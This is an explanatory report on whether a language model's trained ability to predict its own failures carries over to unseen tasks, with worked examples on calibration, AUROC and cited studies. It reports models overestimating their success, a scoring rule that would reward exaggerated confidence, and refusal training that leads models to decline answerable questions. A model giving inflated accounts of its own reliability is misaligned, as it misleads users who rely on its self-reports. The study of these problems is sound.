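# Whether a language model's knowledge of its own weaknesses carries over from training tasks to unseen tasks

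## What it means for a model to know its weaknesses, and what counts as an unseen task

A large language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text. People use such models to solve mathematics problems, answer examination questions and write software. The answers read equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so users would like some warning of failure, which the model itself might provide. Self-assessment is a model's prediction of whether, or how often, it will succeed at a task. It can be expressed as a number, such as a 70% chance of success, or as an action, such as passing the task to a stronger system. Models not trained in self-assessment tend to do it badly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from three families to predict their success on programming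 tasks, and every model overestimated it.

Developers can train a model on its own marked results to better predict which questions it will get wrong, but this ability may not carry over to unmarked work. Suppose a developer marks a model's answers to a few thousand mathematics and science questions and trains it until it predicts its errors well. The developer then gives the model programming jobs, with no answer key and nobody to check the results. If the model accepts one job and declines another, does its choice indicate which job it is more likely to do correctly?

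Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar case in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained small models on either 2,260 mathematics questions or 3,266 science questions, then collected the models' predictions on 722 Python problems. They still had to mark the Python problems to score the predictions. In every experiment in this area, the evidence about unmarked work comes from marked work that the researchers kept out of training.

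"Knowing" is shorthand throughout. A model knows a weakness, in this sense, if its predictions match its results. Nothing about awareness follows.

### From marked answers to trained predictions

The marks become training targets called outcome labels, which record whether the model's own attempts were right or wrong. A single attempt makes a poor label because a model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model attempt each question five times. They labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, but required three successes for multiple-choice science questions, where a lucky guess is much more likely.

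The choice of rule changes what the model learns to predict. If a model solves a problem one time in five, the problem gets the label "solvable" with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, under the mathematics rule, but only about 6% under the science rule. Labels can also be finer than yes or no, such as the percentage of questions of some kind that the model answered correctly.

Supervised fine-tuning is the more direct way to use the labels. It pairs each question with the response the model should give (here, the correct prediction) and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and the developer rewards the good ones. Yang and colleagues had the model respond to each question sixteen times, each time writing a short analysis and then a decision to solve the question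 or hand it over. A decision scored +1 if it matched the label and −1 otherwise, and each update made responses that scored above the average for that question more probable.

Both methods can change the same weights that the model uses to solve the problems. A model may therefore get worse at mathematics while it learns to predict its own performance, and the earlier labels would then be out of date. Yang and colleagues graded each model again after training and scored its predictions against the new grades.

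The timing of the prediction also matters. Before an attempt, a model has only the question to go on. During the attempt it has some of the work, and afterwards it has a finished answer to inspect. Barkan and colleagues asked for a prediction before single-step Python tasks. On longer software tasks, they asked after each tool call (a command the model issues to a computer), for up to seventy calls, and again after the model had submitted its work. A developer deciding whether to hand over a job mostly wants the prediction made beforehand, because the later ones require running part or all of the attempt.

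It can be hard to separate a model's judgment before a task from its judgment during the task, because reasoning models write out long working before they reply. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that when such models were asked how confident they were about a mathematics problem, they tried to solve it. Barkan and colleagues turned the hidden working off on their single-step tasks for this reason. Trying a problem is a sensible way for a model to find out whether it can solve it, but doing so doesn't show foresight, save effort, or help with tasks too long to try first.

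### Level, ordering and model-specific weakness

A model can be right about some aspects of its own performance and wrong about others. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) draws the following distinctions for models that take images as well as text. Overall level is a model's average success rate over a set of tasks. Ordering is how tasks, or kinds of task, rank by the model's success rate on them. Much of the ordering is shared difficulty, the part common to all or most models. A model-specific weakness is a task or kind of task on which the model does worse than other models' results would suggest.

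The table uses an invented example to show the differences. It gives the success rates, in percent, of a group of other models and of the model under test on four kinds of task, along with three forecasts the model might make about itself. The lower rows score each forecast, assuming that there are equally many questions of each kind and that the model gives the same figure for every question of a kind.

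| | Other models | The model | Flat forecast | Generic forecast | Inflated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 90 | 85 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
| Counting | 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| Charts | 70 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 90 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 55 | 70 | 55 | 65 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Pairs in the right order | | | none | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calibration error (points) | | | 0 | 7.5 | 10 |
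| AUROC | | | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Partial correlation | | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The flat forecast gets the level exactly right but doesn't rank the tasks. It would help someone decide how much checking the model's work needs in general, but not which tasks to give to another system.

The generic forecast also gets the level right, and it puts five of the six pairs in the right order. It gets only counting and charts the wrong way round, because this model differs from the others in being weak at counting and strong at charts. The forecast is the other models' averages minus five points, so anyone with those averages and the model's overall score could have made it without asking the model anything.

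The inflated forecast is ten points too high on every line, but it orders all six pairs correctly and shows both the weakness in counting and the strength in charts. Subtracting ten points from every line would correct it. No similar correction would fix the generic forecast, because it lacks the information about counting.

How much model-specific weakness there is to know about in real models depends heavily on the tasks. Kim and Moon attribute 44% of the variation in their image models' accuracies to the difficulty of the kind of task, 36% to the models' overall levels and 20% to what remains, most of which is real and not sampling noise. For a test of capability across text subjects, Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, put the model-specific share of the reliable variation at about 4%. The 20% and 4% figures come from different formulas and different tasks, so they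 aren't directly comparable. Where the share is as low as 4%, a failure to find model-specific knowledge is weak evidence of anything, because the models have so little model-specific weakness to know about.

### What the usual measures detect

Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities of success match its actual success rates. To compute calibration error, researchers group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the share of tasks the model solved, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If the model solves 70% of the tasks it gave a 70% chance of solving, the error for that group is zero. Barkan and colleagues use a simpler measure, overconfidence, which is the predicted success rate minus the true one.

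These mainly measure level, and the table shows how badly they can mislead on anything else. The flat forecast gets a perfect score of zero, while the inflated forecast, easily the most informative of the three, comes last. Some researchers, including Moran and Whiting, use "calibration" to mean the ability to rank tasks, which is called discrimination here.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen task the model solved received higher confidence than a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so adding ten points to every forecast doesn't change it.

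AUROC also doesn't show where the ordering came from. In the example, the generic forecast reaches 0.60 on shared difficulty alone, and correct knowledge of the model's own peculiarities adds only 0.06. AUROC doesn't distinguish between ordering kinds of task and ordering questions within a kind, either. The inflated forecast stops at 0.66 because it treats all counting questions alike, though the model solves some and fails others. A model that has learned only to tell school arithmetic from competition problems can get a high AUROC on a test set that mixes the two.

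Macro F1 applies when the model makes a decision instead of stating a number, and it is the main measure Yang and colleagues report. Each of the two decisions, solving and handing over, has its own F1 score, which combines precision (the share of decisions of that type that were right) and recall (the share of cases calling for that decision that received it). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores.

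Yang and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, of which the model can solve 60. It chooses to solve 70, correctly in 50 cases, and hands over 30, correctly in 20. Its F1 is 0.77 for solving and 0.57 for handing over, which gives a macro F1 of 0.67. A model that attempted all 100 would score 0.75 for solving and 0 for handing over, for a macro F1 of about 0.38. Macro F1 is therefore low for a model that attempts everything. But it combines how often the model chooses to solve with how well it separates the questions it can solve from those it can't. It also gives full credit for recognizing questions that are hard for models in general.

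One of their trained models shows why a matching rate is not enough. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%, so the two rates were almost identical. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with about 71% if it had chosen the same share of questions at random.

Model-specific weakness needs a measure that takes the other models' results into account, and the usual one is partial correlation: the correlation between the forecast and the results after removing from both whatever the other models' average explains. Kim and Moon do it with two straight-line fits. Write *R* for the other models' average on a kind of task, *y* for the model's accuracy and *p* for its forecast. Then

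*y* = α + β*R* + *e*  and  *p* = α′ + β′*R* + *d*,

and the score is the correlation between the leftovers *d* and *e* across the kinds of task.

In the example, the first line has a slope of 0.7 and predicts scores of 80.5, 73.5, 66.5 and 59.5% for the model. The leftovers are +4.5 for spatial tasks, −13.5 for counting, +13.5 for charts and −4.5 for mathematics. The inflated forecast has the same leftovers and scores 1. The flat and generic forecasts lie exactly on straight lines against *R*, so they have no leftovers and score 0 by convention. This partial correlation detects only model-specific knowledge, and a forecast can score well on it even if its overall level is far off.

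The line-fitting can't be replaced by subtracting the other models' average from both forecast and accuracy and correlating the differences, because both differences would then contain the same average. In the example, the flat forecast, which doesn't rank the tasks at all, would score +0.32. Kim and Moon found values of +0.18 and +0.34 for flat forecasts with two real models. Over the eleven kinds of task they score, chance alone typically produces values of around 0.3 in either direction for a single model, so an average over many models is more reliable than any one model's value.

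### The other-model control

Partial correlation is one version of a more general test, the other-model control, which *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced for models' predictions about their own behaviour. The control compares a model's predictions about itself with predictions made by a different model, or learned from a different model's results. In its original form, researchers train a second model on a record of the first model's behaviour, then have both models predict what the first will do. If the first model predicts no better than the second, its predictions contain nothing that another model couldn't learn from the same record.

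Binder and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with a model that correctly reports that it is bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training contained many corrections of its multiplication, the report is no sign of special access, because another model could have drawn the same conclusion from those corrections. The report could be a sign of special access if the model received no such corrections.

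Researchers can also reverse the comparison and train a model on another model's outcome labels. If it then predicts its own failures as well as it does after training on its own labels, it learned nothing specific to itself from them. Other variants need no training. Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's predictions about itself with three substitutes: its answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general", other models' predictions about themselves, and the average of what other models had actually done. In each case, a model shows self-knowledge only if there is a gap between its own prediction and the substitute.

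A prediction that fails this control can still be useful. In the programming case, nobody has marked the other models' programs either, so there are no averages to consult, and a fair sense of what models in general find hard may be the best guide available. Blandfort and Pawar likewise use the other models' measured average to separate the shared part from the model's own, and don't require self-prediction to beat it.

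A pass is weaker evidence of self-knowledge if the only comparison model is much less capable, because any shared difficulty that model fails to capture will look like self-knowledge. Even a clean pass doesn't show what mechanism produces the model's advantage in predicting itself. *Looking Inward* interprets this advantage as evidence of introspection, whereas *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models but denies that this demonstrates explicit awareness of their own processing. For someone deciding whether to trust a model with unmarked work, that dispute matters less than whether the advantage holds on new tasks.

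### How new is an unseen task?

In this report, an unseen task is one that was not in the model's self-assessment training, though the model may be familiar with it in other ways. For example, a model that has learned to predict its failures in mathematics has usually read a lot of Python in its original training. Programming is still an unseen task for that model if its self-assessment training included no outcome labels from programming.

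Unseen tasks vary widely in how novel they are. The least novel is a new question from a familiar dataset. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested their models on 490 mathematics questions from the same three collections as the training questions. A new dataset in the same subject is slightly more novel. They also used Omni-MATH, a separate collection of competition problems that covers the same subject but differs in wording and mix of difficulty.

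It can be hard to test a model on a new subject without changing anything else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this by keeping the multiple-choice format and assigning whole topics to either training or testing. When Yang and colleagues moved models from mathematics to science, the answer format also changed, from free answers to a choice among about ten options, and so did the rule for calling a question solvable. The format matters because a guess is right a quarter of the time with four options but almost never with a free answer, so a success rate learned in one format can be wrong in the other even if the model understands the material equally well.

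A new kind of task is further from training. Kim and Moon removed every counting question, whichever collection it came from, before they tested a model's forecast for counting. Moving from mathematics to programming is about as large a step, but it changes the subject, answer format and kind of work all at once, so if predictions get worse, we can't tell which change was responsible. A test can also be only partly new. Binder and colleagues tested models on datasets that the models had not trained on, but asked about the same properties of the output as in training, such as its second character.

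Labels like "new subject" are therefore coarse, and Yax and colleagues supplement them with a measured distance. They convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then take its average distance from the hundred nearest training questions. On questions close to the training questions, the models' trained confidence followed their accuracy, but on more distant ones it followed the consistency of their answers, that is, how strongly they favoured one option over the rest. Consistent answers are often right, but a model can also pick the same wrong option every time. A single score averaged over near and far questions would have hidden this shift from accuracy to consistency.

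Real work without an answer key is further from the training tasks than any of these. It may combine a new subject, a new format and a new kind of task. It is often long, and people may not agree afterwards on whether it succeeded. Researchers can mark a sample of real jobs after the fact, but the jobs they can mark are likely to be the ones with a clear result. For the rest, a developer has to extrapolate from less novel tasks, and how far that is justified may differ between a model's overall level, its ordering of tasks and its model-specific weaknesses.

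## Why such knowledge might or might not carry over

A model trained on outcome labels could get better at predicting its failures in several ways. The simplest is to learn its average success rate. If it solves 70% of the training questions, predicting a 70% chance of success every time is already an improvement on overconfidence. It could also learn cues of difficulty that anyone can see in the question, such as its topic, length or answer format. Or it could learn to use an internal signal, some quantity inside the model that differs between questions it can and can't answer. One such signal might be familiarity with the names in a question. Another is answer probability, the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer.

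A model can learn something true about itself from outward cues, such as a question's subject. If it is unusually bad at history, it can learn from its labels that it tends to get history questions wrong. But this is a memorized fact about history, so it doesn't help with subjects the labels never covered. An internal signal is at least available on new subjects, because the model computes it afresh for every question, though it may not mean the same thing there.

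### What a scoring rule rewards

A common way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving a question. If it forecasts 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 90% gives 0.25, as does 50%, and 100% gives 0.30. In general, for a forecast *p* and a true chance *q*,

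expected score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecast affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is called proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would not be proper. An honest forecast of 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% would have one of 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

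*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the Brier score with the usual reinforcement learning reward for a correct answer, and *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts it from that reward. The reward for correctness removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence, which would earn a perfect Brier score. If a model has probability *q* of answering correctly and reports *q* as its confidence, its expected total reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². This is 0.49 for a question the model has a 70% chance of solving and zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

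A model's training total counts only its forecasts on scored questions, so its forecasts on unscored programming tasks don't affect the total. A model that forecasts honestly on mathematics but predicts a 95% chance of success on every program gets the same total as one that forecasts honestly on both. The scoring rule therefore gives no reason to expect one model over the other. How a model forecasts on programs depends on how it learned to score well on mathematics.

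### Equal scores in training, different forecasts afterwards

Different ways of forecasting success can score equally well in training but give different forecasts on unseen tasks. In an invented example, half the training questions are short school arithmetic questions, of which the model solves 90%, and half are long competition problems, of which it solves 50%. An internal signal also happens to be strong on the arithmetic and weak on the competition problems. A model that has learned to go by length then makes the same forecast for every training question as one that has learned to go by the signal. Marking more questions of these kinds would not show which of the two a model had learned to use.

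Now the model gets programming tasks and solves 40% of them. The signal is strong on half the tasks, of which the model solves 60%, and weak on the other half, of which it solves 20%. Half the tasks are short, but length is unrelated to the signal or to success.

| | Average only | Length | Internal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (%) | 70 | 90 or 50 | 90 or 50 |
| Brier score, mathematics | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
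| AUROC, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Average forecast for programs (true rate 40%) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Brier score, programs | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| AUROC, programs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Every version of the model overestimates its chance of success on programs by 30 percentage points. The version that uses the signal still ranks programs mostly in the right order. The version that uses length does worse than the one that uses no cue, because it makes confident distinctions that are false for programs. The signal-based forecasts have a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.24 from forecasting 40% every time. Subtracting 30 points from each signal-based forecast would lower the score to 0.20, but someone would have to mark some programs to find out that 30 was the right number.

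This example favours the signal, because long job descriptions in real programming work may well go with difficult jobs. If they do, length would still help somewhat to rank unseen jobs. Most of that ranking would reflect difficulty that models share, and another model could make the same forecast from the text. Yax and colleagues also found that a signal can change its meaning on questions far from the training ones.

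How well this knowledge carries over depends on what the model learned in training. If it learned only its average accuracy, its overall confidence will be right on new tasks only when they happen to be about as hard as the old ones, and it won't be able to tell which questions it is more likely to get wrong. If it learned cues in the questions, its ranking of questions by how likely it is to get them right should hold up on new questions from old subjects but get worse quickly when the subject or format changes. If it learned to use an internal signal, its ranking could stay accurate after such a change and reflect some weaknesses specific to that model, even if its overall confidence becomes wrong. A real model has probably learned some mixture of these, which makes the results harder to interpret.

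On real data, cues in a question can be enough to predict fairly well whether a model will answer it correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured this by predicting the language model LLaMA-3-8B's success from the question text alone. They used a text encoder, a program that turns a question into a list of numbers. It was about 350 times smaller than LLaMA and so could hold little factual knowledge of its own. They then trained a classifier on the encoder's numbers to predict which questions LLaMA would answer correctly. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other collections. LLaMA's success rate on many ParaRel subjects is close to zero or one, so recognizing the subject is often enough to predict the result.

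When Seo and colleagues regrouped ParaRel so that no test subject appeared in training, the encoder's AUROC dropped to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe, a small classifier trained on LLaMA's internal activations, fell from 0.89 to 0.70. A high score on familiar subjects is therefore poor evidence that a predictor uses information about the model.

Some of the cues reflect how answers are marked, not the model's ability. Seo and colleagues mention an answer key that accepts only "physics" as the field of Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician. A predictor can learn that answers to questions with incomplete keys tend to be marked wrong, but this doesn't help a user judge what the model knows.

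### The limit on estimating accuracy without labels

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can, in general, work out a model's success rate on new tasks unless some of its answers there are marked. They study classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed categories. The result holds even if the method knows everything about the labelled training distribution and everything about the new inputs except their right answers.

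Suppose a model completes 100 programming jobs that nobody has marked. In 40 of them, the client asks for an item's position in a list without saying whether counting starts at 0 or 1, and the model always starts at 0. It gets 40 of the other 60 right. The model has therefore done 80 jobs correctly if the client also counts from 0, but only 40 if the client counts from 1.

The training questions, their marks, the job descriptions, the finished programs and every activation inside the model are the same in both worlds, so any self-assessment computed from them must be the same too. But the success rate it has to forecast is 80% in the first world and 40% in the second. A forecast of 80% is therefore forty points too high in the second world. A forecast of 60% is twenty points out in both, and any other forecast would be further out in one of them. Ranking kinds of work by expected success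 is no more reliable than forecasting a rate, because the forty list jobs are the model's best kind of work in one world and its worst in the other.

Formally, let *x* be an input, *y* its right answer and *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) the probability of *y* given *x* under the new conditions. Garg and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, accuracy is identifiable exactly when the available information determines *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) uniquely. Otherwise, at least two versions of *p*ₜ(*y*|*x*) fit that information. For yes-or-no questions, suppose a classifier answers "no" wherever "yes" is likelier under the first version than under the second, and "yes" wherever it is less likely. Its error rate is strictly higher under the first version, but the available information can't show which version is correct. The proof uses a classifier constructed to make the error rates differ. For a particular model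 the differences might cancel out, so the result rules out a method that always works but doesn't rule out estimates that happen to be good.

A mathematics problem has one right answer in every possible world, but that only helps a model that can find the answer. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best possible predictor. A model stuck on a problem faces the same difficulty, because it can't rule out the world in which its answer is wrong. A stronger objection to the two-worlds argument is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A model can multiply two factors back together, or run its program on the examples in the task description. This gives it new information about the right answers, which the argument assumes it doesn't have. Much of the work people would like to give models has no such check.

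Otherwise, estimating accuracy requires an assumption about what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answers for a given input don't. If a new batch from the invented mathematics example contains 20% arithmetic and 80% competition problems, and the model does as well on each kind as before, we can calculate its accuracy as 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58% without anyone marking the answers. This calculation requires every kind of new question to have appeared in training, so it can't be used for programs. Under label shift, the proportions of the right answers change, but the inputs belonging to each answer look as they did before. Garg and colleagues construct a case where the same unlabelled data imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift, and the data can't be used to tell which assumption holds.

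A model's forecasts of its own success, if based on an internal signal, will stay calibrated on new tasks as long as each strength of signal goes with the same chance of success as it did in training, and training covered the strengths that occur. A weaker assumption is that a stronger signal still goes with a higher chance of success. In that case the forecasts will still rank tasks correctly by chance of success, but the forecast chances may be too high or too low. The invented programs satisfy only the weaker assumption. Nobody can confirm either assumption for a new kind of task without marking some of the model's answers.

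Decent evidence suggests that assumptions like these often roughly hold under moderate change. Garg and colleagues' method picks a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of examples above that threshold. If 30% of the old examples were errors and 45% of the new ones fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 55%. Across distorted photographs, re-collected datasets and unfamiliar subgroups, the method's estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. However, the classifiers were still sorting inputs into familiar categories, a much smaller change than going from mathematics to programming. The method also estimates only overall accuracy, and can do so well even when it misjudges many individual examples, as long as the mistakes in each direction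 balance.

### The moving target

Even on the training tasks, labels can go out of date as the model trains. Suppose a model's labels give its success rate on some kind of question as 40%, and fine-tuning raises the rate to 60%. A model that reproduces its labels perfectly would then underestimate its success rate by 20 percentage points.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this dynamic conflict. They studied refusal training, in which a developer replaces a model's wrong answers with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. To see how much the model's ability changes during fine-tuning, they trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty. They chose these questions to add as little new knowledge as possible. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice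 exam covering many subjects. Among the MMLU questions on which its correctness had been below 0.5, correctness rose on 69% after fine-tuning.

That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because correctness here is the probability the model gives to the right option. Even a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 counts, and random drift would raise the probability on roughly half the questions. Still, the figure shows that labels can become outdated even when training isn't meant to add knowledge.

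Zhu and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which refusal training cut accuracy on the trivia collection TriviaQA from 45% to 29%. They attribute such drops to the model refusing questions it could have answered, partly because some labels were out of date once training had changed what the model knew, and partly because very similar questions had opposite labels.

Grading the model again after training, as Yang and colleagues did, makes the evaluation fair but doesn't update what the model has learned. Developers can also collect fresh labels during training, or train a separate predictor while keeping the model's weights fixed so that its abilities don't change. But unseen tasks have no fresh labels. If training on mathematics labels also changes how well the model programs, its forecasts of its programming performance may not reflect the change.

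### Evidence from people

Psychologists have long asked whether judging one's own performance is a general skill or a separate one for each domain. They distinguish metacognitive bias from metacognitive sensitivity, as *Intention offloading* explains. Bias is a person's tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of performance, which corresponds roughly to errors of level. Sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, which corresponds roughly to discrimination.

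*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) is the training study closest to this question. Its 61 participants judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions, one group earned points for calibration, measured as one minus the Brier score, and a control group earned points for performance. The first group became better calibrated than the control group, and the improvement extended to a memory task on which nobody had received feedback.

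Part of that transfer could come from people learning a confidence level that suited their average accuracy. The experimenters adjusted difficulty so that people got about 75% right on nearly every task, including memory for shapes. On their scale, a person who always chose "high confidence" would score 0.81, against 0.75 for always choosing "very high". Learning to choose "high confidence" every time would help equally on any task with the same success rate. Carpenter and colleagues found that both changes in confidence level and better discrimination between right and wrong answers contributed to the improvement. Both tasks also offered two answer options and used the same rating scale, so the format hardly changed.

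Studies without training also suggest that metacognition is partly general and partly domain-specific. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, tested 181 people on four tasks. Both confidence and metacognitive efficiency (discrimination adjusted for task performance) correlated across domains, but enough variation remained unexplained to suggest domain-specific abilities too. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, report both general and domain-specific patterns in brain activity. The human results make it reasonable to look for transfer in language models, but they aren't evidence that a model has any common signal across mathematics and programming.

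### A formal threshold for introspection

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) define introspection as a program's capacity to simulate its own operation, and they suggest that a system needs it to keep improving itself without outside help. They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation. For any procedure *f* that always finishes and turns one program into another, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. If *f* simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and rewrites the program accordingly, the theorem guarantees a program that does all this to its own code.

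Zhang and colleagues offer proofs of several properties of such programs. A finite series of rewrites can turn one of them into any source code. That proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so the resulting program could be worse. They also argue that a finite program that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself, with no outside supply of its code, must contain a description from which it can rebuild the whole. This argument assumes that the program writes out its complete successor each time. A program that edited its code in place could leave most of it unchanged without ever reproducing it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewritten program meets a given standard of performance. They show that a version of their program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial is equivalent to the Gödel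 machine, an earlier theoretical design for a self-rewriting program, and inherits its optimality guarantee if its axioms are consistent.

It remains a conjecture that systems below some level of self-modelling degrade or stall as they modify themselves, while systems above it can keep improving. Zhang and colleagues have no way to measure a language model's level. They think current models fall short, but describe this as an architectural assessment, not a consequence of the theorem. They also assume that an evaluator is available, which is not the case for unmarked work. Given enough computing time, a program with a perfect copy of its own code could predict every answer it will give to the 100 programming jobs. But the copy would be the same whether the client counts from 0 or from 1, so the program could not use it to tell which convention the client uses.

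## What models know of their limits before training on their own results

Studies of existing models show what a model can predict without training on outcome labels, which is the baseline for measuring what that training adds. They can't show whether learned self-knowledge carries over, because the researchers didn't teach the models to predict their failures on one set of tasks and then test them on another. The baseline is also imperfect, because some of these models may already have had practice at stating their confidence. The companies behind the GPT and Claude models don't publish everything that goes into training them.

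### Forecasts before single tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on the 1,140 Python problems in BigCodeBench. For each problem, the model had to reply with only a percentage, its estimated chance of solving the problem in one attempt. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing a problem the model had expected to solve would be "a very costly mistake". They separately had the model write the program to see whether it succeeded.

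Even with this warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most still ranked tasks by their likelihood of success better than chance (AUROC above 0.5).

More capable models weren't reliably better at this. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by their average score on four capability tests. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up the ranking and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either. Claude's improvement began from a low base, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so if the Claude trend has continued, later Claude models should do better than these. The models also made these judgments with hidden reasoning turned off, so they answered without thinking the question through first.

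The experiment did not include another model as a control, so the model's entire ability to tell these tasks apart could come from some tasks being harder for models in general. Other work suggests that models' reports about themselves are often largely generic.

A yes-or-no question is a cruder way to get a forecast. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on 453 hard questions, 198 from a graduate-level science test and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Each model answered every question, then saw it again in a separate conversation and replied yes or no to whether it knew how to solve it. The model's score was the percentage of these replies that matched whether it had answered correctly.

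Li and colleagues report that nearly all the models beat random baselines across their benchmark, but the baseline they give for this test, 20.2, is far too low. A model that replied by tossing a coin would score about 50, however many questions it could answer. A model that got 30% of the questions right would score 70 by always replying "no". Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on every test in the benchmark, so it did better than a coin toss on this one. But its score doesn't show whether it could tell which questions it would get right or mostly predicted failure because the exam was very hard. The reasoning models could also work on the question again before replying, in which case the reply wasn't a forecast.

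Models might find it harder to predict their performance on tasks that need two skills at once than on tasks that need one. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) had 16 models state their confidence before 112 tasks that each combined two of eight domains, such as arithmetic and reasoning about time. Every model had an average confidence above 73% and an accuracy below 54%, so each overestimated its accuracy by more than 19 percentage points.

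Wang goes further and concludes that models can judge their abilities in single domains but can't combine those judgments. His evidence is a measure of how much larger a model's error is on the combined tasks than on single domains:

average over tasks of ( |forecast − accuracy| on the combined task − |forecast − accuracy| in the main domain ).

The models scored between 0.43 and 0.76 on it, where zero would mean that combining domains adds no error. But the errors on combined tasks and in the main domain may not be comparable. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each combined task and correctly forecasts 50%. If each task is marked once, as right or wrong, the forecast is off by 0.5 each time. In the main domain, where accuracy is averaged over many questions, an equally good forecast can have an error of zero. A perfectly calibrated model would then score 0.5, about what many of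 the real models scored. The simple gap between confidence and accuracy is better evidence. It shows the same overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found and gives no sign that combined tasks need a separate explanation.

Wang also tested whether a model's confidence reflects its accuracy in a domain when the task needs that domain without naming it. For each of 11 models, he correlated confidence with accuracy in the domain across about 150 tasks. The correlations were small, from 0.02 to 0.18, and he concludes that self-knowledge doesn't carry over from one domain to another. Because the measure ignores the direction of a correlation, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.07 with that many independent tasks, so the lowest values are no evidence of a connection. The test measured confidence that the models already had, and a model trained on outcome labels might do better.

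### Learning from failures in the same conversation

A model can also learn about itself from its earlier results in a conversation, without any change to its weights. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. The full history stayed in the conversation for later contracts. The model's instructions were to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

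The researchers ran 512 such sequences, one for every possible pattern of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so a model could solve exactly half of the tasks at each position. If it accepts a share *a* of the solvable tasks and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

(*a* − *b*) / 2 dollars.

A perfect judge earns 50 cents per contract. Accepting everything earns nothing, and so does accepting at random.

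GPT-4.1 barely changed over the nine contracts. It stayed highly overconfident, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts, and its profit rose. It had become more selective, but its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Being more selective raises profit only if a model can already tell them apart to some extent.

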